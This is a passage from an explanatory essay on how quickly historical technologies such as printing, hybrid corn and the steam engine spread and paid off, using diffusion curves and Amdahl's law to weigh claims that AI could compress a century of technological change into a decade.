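# How fast past technologies spread, and whether AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade

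## What is being compared, and how the speed of a technology is measured

Economists and economic historians measure the speed of technological change from dates: when someone first built a machine, when a version worth buying came on the market, when most firms or households had one, and when output or health improved as a result. For printing, steam power, electricity, vaccination, nuclear power and computers, the gaps between these dates range from a few years to more than a century.

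Researchers now use these dates to argue about artificial intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to do research would probably bring a "century in a decade", meaning ten years in which technology advances as much as it would in a hundred at the past century's rate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that its large economic effects will take decades. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens between a working invention and its results.

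Compressing a century of technological change into a decade would mean that changes that take 100 years at the historical rate happen in 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the atomic bomb. The first bomb test came about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission, and they calculate that at ten times the speed, the gap would have been around 200 days.

### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

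Some inventions make poor comparisons for AI because they speed up productivity growth only while they are spreading. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Better light made work easier and safer, so productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing bulbs. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher but grew at its old rate.

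A general-purpose technology has a longer-lived effect. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?*, set three criteria for such a technology: many sectors of the economy use it, it keeps improving long after its introduction, and it makes research in those sectors more productive, so that its users develop their own inventions. The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into current, meets all three. A factory that replaced its belts with wires and motors saved energy immediately, and the new layouts that wiring made possible brought a further gain.

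A method of invention is a tool or practice that makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues give the compound microscope as an example, and they count improvements in observation, analysis, communication and the organisation of research. The idea is old in economics. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) described hybrid corn in much the same way, as a procedure for developing superior strains that breeders then had to apply separately to each growing area. A method of invention can raise growth for as long as people use it, because it lowers the cost of every later discovery.

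A technology can aid both production and research, and Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI does. They add that economies have historically been slow to absorb technologies of this importance. Printing and the computer arguably aid both too, since printing spread research findings and computers analyse data. Steam and electricity were used mostly in production. The distinction matters because the case for compressing a century of change into a decade depends much more on AI as a researcher than on AI as an office tool.

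Baily and colleagues give sixteen examples of general-purpose technologies, adapted from earlier work by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. Their list includes five of the historical cases (printing, the steam engine, electricity, the computer and the internet) but not vaccination or nuclear power. Vaccination serves one purpose, though a very large one. Nuclear power reaches most of its users as ordinary electricity, so they can invent little with it that they could not have invented with power from coal.

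Vaccines and nuclear energy still belong in the comparison. A vaccine has to be tested in people and then reach whole populations, and it is far from obvious that faster thinking would shorten either step much. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put drug development among the fields that AI would speed up less. Nuclear energy developed very fast under wartime pressure, but the spread of nuclear power stations later stalled. Including it also makes the sample less biased. Economists call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread everywhere, so a sample of only general-purpose technologies would leave out those that stalled.

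### Four intervals

The history of a technology divides into four intervals. Hybrid corn, the crop that Griliches studied, shows how they fit together.

| Interval | From | To | Hybrid corn in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention wait | the moment someone could first have built it | its invention | perhaps 1876 to 1918 |
| Development time | first demonstration | a version people can usefully use | 1918 to the early 1930s |
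| Diffusion | a useful version becomes available | most possible users have it | early 1930s to about 1960 |
| Payoff delay | wide adoption | a visible effect on productivity, health or institutions | about one harvest |

Charles Darwin published his experiments on crossing plants in 1876. The breeder Donald Jones produced the "double cross", the basis of commercial hybrid corn, around 1918. Seed companies began selling hybrid seed on a substantial scale in the early 1930s, and hybrids grew from about 0.1 percent of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96 percent in 1960.

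"Hybrid corn took forty years" is therefore true of two different periods. About forty years passed between Darwin's experiments and the double cross, which is an invention wait. Another forty passed between the double cross and near-universal use, which includes both development time and diffusion. The phrase would be wrong as a description of payoff delay, because hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties and a farmer had the extra corn in the same year. For electricity in factories, the forty years that historians usually quote run from the first power stations to the productivity gains of the 1920s, so they include diffusion and payoff delay.

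*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) arrives at the same number across countries, estimating an average adoption lag of 41 years for 31 technologies. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention, anywhere in the world, and its arrival in a given country. It includes any development time after the invention, but not the time the technology then takes to reach most people in that country, which may be long.

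The invention wait is the least certain of the four intervals because it depends on a judgement about what people could have done but didn't. Darwin knew that crossed plants were more vigorous, but serious research on hybrid corn began only in the first years of the twentieth century. Someone who thinks breeders needed the genetics of that period would put the wait at ten or fifteen years instead of forty. The payoff delay is also hard to date, because it often depends on complementary changes that rarely have a single date. These are the new buildings, skills, organisations, laws and further inventions that a technology needs before it pays off. Hybrid corn needed hardly any, because farmers planted the new seed in the same fields.

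Narayanan and Kapoor's guide divides the process somewhat differently. It splits development into models and the products built on them, and diffusion into the time individuals need to learn and the time organisations and laws need to change. The last stage covers much of what falls under payoff delay here. The guide has no counterpart to the invention wait, though a machine that invents things might be expected to make the largest difference there.

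### The diffusion curve

Diffusion is the interval that economists measure best, because it tends to follow a regular shape. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up until about half of the eventual users have the technology, and then slows down again. The usual description of this S-shape is the logistic curve:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here Y is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, t₀ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and b is the growth rate. Adoption grows by a proportion of roughly b each year at first, then by a smaller proportion as fewer people remain without the technology.

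The standard measure of duration is the time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. To find it, set Y equal to 0.1K. The denominator must then equal 10, so e^(−b(t − t₀)) equals 9, which puts the date at t₀ − (ln 9)/b. Setting Y equal to 0.9K makes the same term equal to 1/9 and puts the date at t₀ + (ln 9)/b. The difference between the two dates is

2 ln 9 / b ≈ 4.4 / b

Doubling the growth rate halves the time it takes to climb from 10 to 90 percent. The climb takes about 44 years at a growth rate of 0.1 a year, 22 years at 0.2, and just under nine at 0.5.

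Other percentage windows on the same curve give different durations. Griliches used 12 to 88 percent, for which the constant is close to 4, so a growth rate of 1.00 meant about four years and a rate of 0.5 meant about eight. Levinson, in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026), shows that several rules for dating the phases of a logistic curve, some based on elaborate geometry, amount to choosing a percentage window. In an artificial example with a growth rate of 0.35, the narrowest rule gives a period of rapid growth of about 7.5 years. The 10-to-90 rule gives about 12.5 years for the same curve, so two historians who agree on all the facts could still report durations five years apart.

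The starting date and the growth rate also have different causes, which a single figure for duration hides. Griliches took the year in which an area planted 10 percent of its corn with hybrids as the year in which good seed became available there. Parts of Iowa passed that mark in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Most of that gap was development time rather than slowness among southern farmers, because good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the middle of the 1940s. The growth rate depended on how much farmers stood to gain, and those who stood to gain most switched fastest. Hybrids had about the same percentage advantage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on good land.

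In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrids levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent of the acreage because they were unprofitable on the poorer land. Since the formula measures adoption as a share of that ceiling, "ninety percent adoption" there could mean 27 percent of the fields. A few years of rapid adoption also don't show where a young technology will level off. The early part of a logistic curve looks like exponential growth, and a high ceiling far in the future fits it about as well as a low ceiling close at hand.

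A count of adopters also doesn't show how much they use the technology. Almost no Iowa farmers planted their whole corn crop with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was higher than the share of land planted with it. Economists call the second quantity intensity of use, and for electricity they might measure it in kilowatt-hours per person. Fink and colleagues report earlier findings that the logistic curve is no longer a good approximation when intensity is included. They therefore estimate arrival and intensity separately, using a curve with no fixed upper limit.

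The choice of population matters at least as much. Stokey (2018) summarises a study by Edwin Mansfield of twelve innovations in American coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half of the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Neither this average nor the much longer 41-year adoption lag measures the speed of technology in general. Mansfield followed firms within single industries of one rich country, while the 41-year figure measures how long technologies took to reach countries all over the world.

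### Speeding up one part of a process

AI might shorten some intervals a great deal and others hardly at all, so the effect on the total depends on how long each one was to begin with. Suppose a process takes a time T, and a share p of that time goes to a part that becomes s times faster. That part now takes pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

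1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about the limits of parallel computing.

Suppose research takes up nine years of a ten-year project. If research becomes 100 times faster, those nine years shrink to about 33 days. The remaining year does not change, so the project takes 1.09 years, which is an overall speed-up of about 9 times. If research had taken up only five of the ten years, the same improvement would cut the project to 5.05 years, a speed-up of about 2 times.

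| Share of the time that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column gives the limit, 1/(1 − p). For the whole process to become ten times faster, a stage that becomes instantaneous must have taken 90 percent of the original time, and a stage that becomes 100 times faster must have taken almost 91 percent.

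For a present-day example, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) divides a software engineer's work into rough thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and answering for it. AI has sped up the coding. Even if coding became instantaneous, the whole job would be only one and a half times faster if the other two parts took as long as before, and Narayanan says they have, if anything, grown. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects that AI may well learn to do much of the deciding and checking too, perhaps in companies organised around it from the start. In terms of the formula, Mounk expects p to rise, but the formula can't be used to test this because p is one of its inputs.

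The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. When fields of research advance in parallel, overall progress is instead a weighted average of their rates. Suppose half of all technological progress comes from a field that becomes 100 times faster, and half from a field that does not speed up at all. Average progress then rises about fiftyfold, whereas two equal stages in sequence would speed up only about twofold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the average when they argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up a century's worth even if medicine stood still. But a new drug that needs both a molecule designed by computer and a clinical trial cannot be ready until the trial ends. Which calculation applies depends on how far progress in one field can substitute for progress in another.

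## Printing: cheap copies within decades, wider effects over centuries

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. He cast individual letters in a mould, coated them with an oily ink, and pressed paper against them with a wooden screw press much like those already used on farms. A printer could set a page, print hundreds of copies, then reuse the letters for another page.

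Only part of this was new. East Asian printers had used carved wooden blocks since the Tang dynasty, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, and block printing was common in Europe by the fourteenth century. A block prints only the page carved into it, which suits texts that stay in demand for generations. Printers of Tibetan prayers store their blocks and reuse them, according to UCLA's coursebook on the history of the book. Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) dates movable characters in China to about 1000 CE, which would mean Europe took more than four centuries longer to invent them. But a press needs cheap paper, and paper mills reached German towns such as Nuremberg and Cologne only between 1390 and 1450. If the lack of cheap paper was what held printing back, the delay was a few decades at most.

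Casting the type was the hard part of printing, because the metal had to be strong, free of pores and able to keep its shape as it cooled. This took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) describes how carefully the first printers guarded their methods. When one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the partner's house to take a press apart and destroy the evidence of their work. Nearly all the printers who set up presses elsewhere before 1500 were Germans, and most had been apprentices in Mainz or had learned from former apprentices. The first known printed instructions for casting type appeared only in 1540. Anyone who could not make type had to buy a full set of equipment, which cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, so many printers wandered from town to town looking for a backer.

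### Presses, books and prices to 1500

By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 cities, including 60 of the 100 largest. These cities held 58 percent of the urban population for which Dittmar has figures. They made up only 11 percent of the 1,811 towns and cities in the countries Dittmar covers, so diffusion had barely started by the usual 10-to-90-percent measure, but most small towns had little need of a press. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, counts more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities by 1600.

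The number of books grew much faster than the number of printing towns. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated western European output over thirteen centuries. Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* reproduces their totals:

| Century | Manuscripts (millions) | Printed copies (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 | none |
| 15th | 5.0 | 12.6 |
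| 16th | not estimated | 217 |
| 17th | not estimated | 532 |
| 18th | not estimated | 984 |

Book output was already rising before Gutenberg. AI Impacts calculates from the same data that output doubled about every 104 years before the press and about every 43 years afterwards. The 104-year figure is uncertain because the manuscript estimates depend on many corrections for lost books.

Book prices fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500, but the cost of copying fell much further. According to Our World in Data, the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins in 1483 for 1,025 copies of a work by Plato, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy, or about 341 times as much per copy. Printers still had to buy expensive paper and wait for a whole print run to sell. If those other costs had stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that copying had made up about two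 thirds of the price of a book. The calculation is rough because it compares one press with an average for many kinds of book, but it explains why prices could fall by only two thirds even though copying had become almost free.

### Dittmar's study of city growth

Dittmar studied whether the press made cities grow. Few income figures exist for individual cities in this period, so Dittmar used population instead. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a growing city had to attract migrants, usually with work and higher wages. Dittmar matched the 205 printing cities, identified from a British Library catalogue and two histories of printing, with population estimates at 100-year intervals.

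Cities that had a press by 1500 grew no faster than others between 1400 and 1500, within the margin of error. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew 0.19 log points more than other cities, after adjustment for size, ports, rivers, universities, capitals and political institutions, so they ended the century about 21 percent larger than similar cities without a press. In a smaller group of 202 cities with complete records, the advantage was 0.34 log points, or about 40 percent.

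Printers might simply have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz. Because the skill travelled with a few craftsmen, cities near Mainz were more likely to get an early press, whatever their prospects. If distance affected growth only by way of printing, then

effect of a press = (effect of distance on growth) / (effect of distance on having a press)

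Dividing the rounded estimates, −0.03 by −0.06, gives 0.5. The unrounded figure is 0.58 log points, or 78 percentage points more growth over the century. Dittmar found no significant effect after replacing distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

The study is good evidence that printing helped cities grow, but weaker evidence of how much. The 0.58 estimate has a standard error of 0.29, so the 95 percent range runs from almost nothing to a tripling of population. The check on earlier growth is also imprecise. Between 1400 and 1500 the estimated effect of distance was −0.05, which is larger than the later effect but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for 18 to 68 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that printing cities did not grow at the expense of the others.

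Nearly all of the gain came in ports. Among the 45 ports with complete records, those with a press grew about four times as large as they otherwise would have, while the effect in other cities was close to zero. Dittmar argues that this is because print taught commercial skills. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade, and hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and business followed by 1550. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, so the benefits stayed largely local.

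Cities that adopted printing got their first press in 1476 on average, and by 1600 they had grown faster than cities without one. Because there is only one population figure per century, the delay before this extra growth could have been twenty years or more than a hundred. The advantage was smaller and statistically uncertain over the next two centuries. Many printing cities in Germany and the Netherlands lost much of their population in religious wars, and printed propaganda had helped to spread the conflict.

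### Why national income hardly moved

Economists have found no trace of the press in national productivity or income per head, partly because the direct savings from cheaper books would have been too small to detect in surviving records. For example, if a country spent half of one percent of its income on books, a two-thirds fall in their price would save a third of one percent of income, spread over fifty years.

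Income per head is also a poor measure of progress where population grows to match the food supply, because better technology may lead to more people rather than richer ones. This is partly why Dittmar looked at city sizes. Baten and van Zanden note in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* that real wages fell in most European countries after 1450, as populations rose. By the early eighteenth century, only Britain and the Netherlands had regained their late medieval wage levels.

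Over longer periods, Baten and van Zanden do find that countries that published more titles per head in the first half of a century tended to have faster wage growth, or a smaller fall in wages, by the second half. In the late eighteenth century the Netherlands published 538 titles a year per million people and Britain 198, against almost 7 in Japan and about 3 in China. These figures partly predict which economies grew fastest between 1820 and 1913. However, richer people buy more books. Baten and van Zanden test for this, but the countries also differed in many other ways. China's low figure also shows that having the technique early did not guarantee many new titles.

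### The Ottoman delay

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, in 1493. The adoption lag was about 43 years, close to the 41-year average that Fink and colleagues found for other technologies. But these printers used Hebrew type. Ottoman Turkish was written in Arabic script, and no press in the capital printed a book in that script until 1729, after Sultan Ahmed III licensed the printer Ibrahim Müteferrika. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts only 24 books from Istanbul by 1800, in about 13,000 copies altogether.

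The traditional explanation, that two Ottoman sultans banned printing on pain of death in 1485 and 1515, relies on edicts that nobody has found. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, accept that the edicts are doubtful but argue that rulers restricted printing all the same, because it threatened their income. Religious scholars taught largely by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to their taxes. Printed books would have weakened the scholars and made taxes harder to collect. In the economists' model the ruler's revenue is

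R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

Here θ is how freely people may use the technology, starting at 1 for no use. S₀ is the economy's original surplus, β₀ sets the ruler's share of it, and γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy. Revenue rises with θ only while 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is below −1, any use lowers the ruler's revenue, so a complete ban is best for the ruler. If γ is only slightly negative, the ruler gains by allowing some or all uses.

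The model accounts for how quickly the Ottomans adopted firearms, which strengthened the sultan's control over taxpayers. It also fits the date of the licence, since religious scholars had lost much of their standing by the eighteenth century. But nobody can measure γ directly, so the argument depends on how well the model fits the historical record.

Others blame the scribes. A visitor in 1682 heard that Istanbul had 80,000 copyists, who would have had good reason to object to the press. Ayalon points out that European scribes had the same reason but failed to stop it. Coşgel and colleagues write that the scribes' guild in Paris delayed the press by only about twenty years. In *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, Başaran (2023) shows that calligraphers and religious scholars later worked in the state's press as designers, editors and directors.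 That evidence comes mostly from the nineteenth century, and calligraphers and scholars in 1500 may have felt differently.

Weak demand best explains why Ottoman printers produced so little after they received permission in 1727. Historians put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 percent as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century western Europe. Coşgel and colleagues counter that printing creates readers, and they note that the state barred books on Islamic subjects until 1802, which closed off a market that was probably large. Yet when printing took off, with 278 books in the decade after 1831, only 22 percent were religious. Much of the new demand came from schools and the government. The main obstacle was probably the lack of permission before 1727 and the shortage of readers afterwards.

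### Eisenstein, Johns and trust in print

Historians of Europe disagree about how much the press changed by itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) argues that the press transformed knowledge. Scribes added new mistakes whenever they copied a text. Printing gave scholars in distant cities the same page, table or map, so they could compare sources and send corrections for the next edition. In Eisenstein's view, this made the revival of ancient learning permanent and prepared the way for modern science.

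Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that presses did not automatically produce reliable texts. Printers pirated one another's books and issued careless editions, and buyers could not be sure the named author had written what was on the page. People had to build trust in print through rules and reputations. In England, the Stationers' Company, the London guild that controlled the trade, did much of that work.

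The Ottoman case supports Johns. When Müteferrika received permission to print, the empire's chief religious official appointed three judges to check the books for mistakes and a fourth scholar to oversee the proofreading. But European merchants were buying printed interest tables within a few decades of Gutenberg, and those tables were useful only to buyers who trusted the numbers. Readers seem to have trusted books sooner when they could check them against experience than when they had to take the author's word. If Johns is right, the complementary changes that printing needed included ways of deciding what to believe.

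### Did society need 150 to 200 years to adjust?

People often say that society took 150 to 200 years to adjust to the printing press. Counting from 1450, the adjustment would have ended between 1600 and 1650.

| Event | Date | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| First known printed mathematics textbook | 1478 | 28 |
| Presses in 205 cities, prices down by two thirds | 1500 | 50 |
| Martin Luther's protest against the Church, soon spread by pamphlets | 1517 | 67 |
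| Printed instructions for casting type | 1540 | 90 |
| The Catholic Church's list of prohibited books | 1559 | 109 |
| Faster growth of printing cities visible in the data | by 1600 | up to 150 |
| End of the Thirty Years' War | 1648 | 198 |
| First book from Müteferrika's press in Istanbul | 1729 | 279 |

The figure of 150 to 200 years holds if adjustment means the end of the religious wars, though those wars had many causes besides printing. It is much too long for commerce and for the Reformation, which used pictures and public readings to reach people who could not read. It is too short for printing in Ottoman Turkish. Because the figure depends on the end point chosen, it should not be used as a general delay between an information technology and its effects.

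Europe's presses turned out more than four times as many books in the eighteenth century as in the sixteenth, as the table of book output shows. Yet printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, and Dutch book prices only halved. Most of the growth must therefore have come from demand, as populations grew, more people learned to read and schools ordered textbooks. Copying books became cheap within about fifty years, much as copying software now costs almost nothing, but the readers, institutions and official permission that printing's wider effects depended on took centuries to follow.

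## Steam: a century of improvement before it moved the economy

Unlike the printing press, the steam engine changed so much that its early and late versions were almost different technologies. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, but steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1870.

### From Newcomen to high pressure

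In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the air outside pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. The machine was simple and reliable, but every stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next load of steam had to reheat it.

James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, saved fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. In the 1810s the Cornish engineers Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf saved more fuel by using steam at high pressure. A valve cut off the supply partway through the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston as it expanded. Woolf's compound engine let the steam expand in two cylinders, one after the other.

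Engineers of the time measured fuel economy by "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. One horsepower for an hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so

coal per horsepower-hour = (84 × 1.98 million) / duty ≈ 166 million / duty

The table applies this formula to the duties that Nuvolari (2001) gives in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*.

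| Pumping engine | Duty (millions) | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, before John Smeaton's improvements | about 5 | 33 |
| Newcomen, as improved by Smeaton in 1772 | 9.45 | 18 |
| Watt, first engines | 18 | 9 |
| Watt, mature design | 26 | 6.4 |
| Cornish high-pressure, average in the early 1840s | just over 50 | 3.3 |
| Cornish high-pressure, best in the early 1840s | about 100 | 1.7 |

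*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) gives 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for Newcomen's engines, 12.5 for Watt's, 5 for high-pressure engines in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 for engines in the early twentieth. The later figures are higher than the Cornish ones, probably because they describe factory engines rather than carefully tended pumps. In both sets of figures, coal use fell by more than nine tenths. The best Cornish pumps were about as fuel-efficient as early twentieth-century engines some sixty years earlier.

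Together, the improvements after Watt cut the coal use of the best steam engines by a larger proportion than Watt had. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes these later gains as less dramatic, which is true of each individual step.

Lower fuel use opened new markets for the engine. Newcomen's engine suited coal mines, where fuel was cheap, and some ironworks used it to keep their water wheels turning in dry weather. Cornwall's copper and tin mines had to ship their coal from Wales, and they became the first important market for Watt's engine. Watt and his business partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801.

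Steam engines did little except pump water until the 1780s. *The Steam Revolution* (2021) attributes their move into factories to the fuel savings of Watt's engine, the cotton industry's demand for power, and new engines that could turn a shaft. High-pressure engines became economical in cotton mills only after the invention of the improved Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

Railways are an exception to this pattern. Trevithick's early high-pressure engines had no condenser and burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's, but they were small enough to put on wheels.

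### How much steam added to growth

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker in Britain in two parts. The first part, from each worker having more steam power, is the share of national income earned by steam engines multiplied by the growth rate of steam horsepower per worker. The second part, from steam power becoming cheaper, is the saving on all the horsepower in use, as a share of national income, divided by the number of years in the period.

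From 1870 to 1910, income from steam engines was about 2.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national income, on the 9.66 million horsepower in use. Spread over forty years, that saving adds 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

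| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added very little to economic growth at first, even though its use was growing quickly. Horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, faster than after 1870. But income from engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, so this growth added just 0.004 percentage points a year. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that the first industries to use steam were a small part of the economy, and draws on this result to argue that AI's full effects will also take time.

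Steam was also still expensive. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. British water wheels supplied 70,000 horsepower in 1760 and 160,000 in 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, when steam had only just matched them. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines burned only a tenth of England's coal in 1800.

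Crafts's method leaves out any help that steam gave to other inventions. This probably matters little before 1850, because inventors developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. After 1850, smoother engines and cheaper shipping may have brought further gains, which would make steam's effect larger but not earlier. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since the money spent on engines and railways would have gone to something else.

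The 2003 working paper puts steam's main effect about 80 years after Watt's patent, while Crafts's published article of 2004 puts the peak about 100 years after Watt's invention. Both figures fit the table, where the peak period runs from 81 to 101 years after the patent. Counting from Newcomen's engine would add another 57 years, so any single figure for steam's delay depends on which engine is treated as the invention.

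### The price of coal and labour

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain developed the steam engine because its high wages and cheap coal made it worth paying for machines that burned coal and saved labour. The evidence on coal is good, since engines spread first on the coalfields and Newcomen's wasteful design depended on cheap coal more than Watt's did. The evidence on wages is weaker for the engine itself, because early engines mostly pumped water and often competed with water wheels, which also needed few workers.

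Cheap coal encouraged people to buy engines but gave them little reason to buy economical ones. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, examine why Cornwall took up high-pressure engines early while the mills of Lancashire kept Watt's low-pressure design. A buyer's choice depends on the price of coal at which the two engines cost the same to own and run:

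p* = (K_H − K_L)(i + d) / ((C_L − C_H)H)

Here K_H and K_L are the purchase prices per horsepower of the high-pressure and low-pressure engines, i is the interest rate, and d is the depreciation rate. C_H and C_L are the coal each engine burns per horsepower-hour, and H is the hours worked per year. The high-pressure engine is the better purchase only if coal costs more than p*.

An owner who already has a low-pressure engine has paid for it, so K_L drops out of the formula and the break-even coal price rises. If a high-pressure engine cost one and a half times as much as a low-pressure one, the coal price that justified replacing a working engine would be three times the price that justified choosing high pressure for a new mill. Lancashire had cheap coal and many working engines, so its mill owners may have had good reason to wait. France, where coal was scarce, adopted Woolf's compound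 engine widely in the 1820s.

Many English engineers also refused to believe the Cornish results, which prices don't explain. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* quotes the Lancashire engineer William Fairbairn, who complained of "the fears and prejudices of the manufacturers". In 1838 another engineer, G. H. Palmer, calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines had reported more than 80 million by the late 1820s. The theory was wrong, but physicists didn't replace it until around 1850, and until then mill owners had little evidence besides the Cornish reports.

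### Watt's patent

Watt's patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered every engine with a separate condenser. His firm, Boulton and Watt, charged users a third of the money they saved on coal compared with running a Newcomen engine. Nuvolari argues that the patent held back progress because the firm refused to license rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a compound engine in 1781. The economists Boldrin and Levine estimate that Watt's use of the law delayed the industrial revolution by a decade or two.

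Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, disputes that the patent caused a delay, citing new archival evidence that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, argue that engineers avoided high pressure because they thought it too dangerous. They add that the patent may even have hastened high-pressure engines, which could work without Watt's condenser.

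Evidence from after 1800, when Watt's patent expired, suggests that the patent was not the main obstacle to steam's improvement and spread. Horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly between 1800 and 1830 than in the forty years before, and the cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell. Cornish mine owners no longer had to pay Watt's fees, but they let their engines deteriorate for about ten years. The patent may well have delayed the compound engine, but a delay of a decade or two would still be a small part of the time steam took to affect the whole economy.

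### Shared data in Cornwall

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began publishing *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the county's engines first compiled by Joel Lean. It listed each engine's design, operation and duty. Average duty rose from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million in the early 1840s, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to over 100 million.

Nuvolari attributes much of this to data sharing. No theory could predict how a change in the boiler or valves would affect the whole engine, so engineers had to compare existing engines and make small changes. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Engineers worked for one mine after another, so they wanted the public to see their good results. They also largely stopped taking out patents. Cornwall accounted for 12 of the 128 British steam patents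 up to 1812, counting those Woolf took out in London, but only 9 of the 1,007 granted between 1813 and 1852.

The effect of the reports is hard to separate from other changes. Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type at about the time the reports began and did not patent it, so duty would probably have risen somewhat anyway. Copper mining was also expanding, which gave engineers many new engines to try ideas on. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, although the reports continued until 1904.

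The scheme was hard to copy. Proposals for similar reports in the textile districts failed, and the Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855 partly on the Cornish model, attracted only a small share of engine owners. Competing mill owners had less reason than Cornish investors to care whether their neighbours' engines improved.

### American mills and their water wheels

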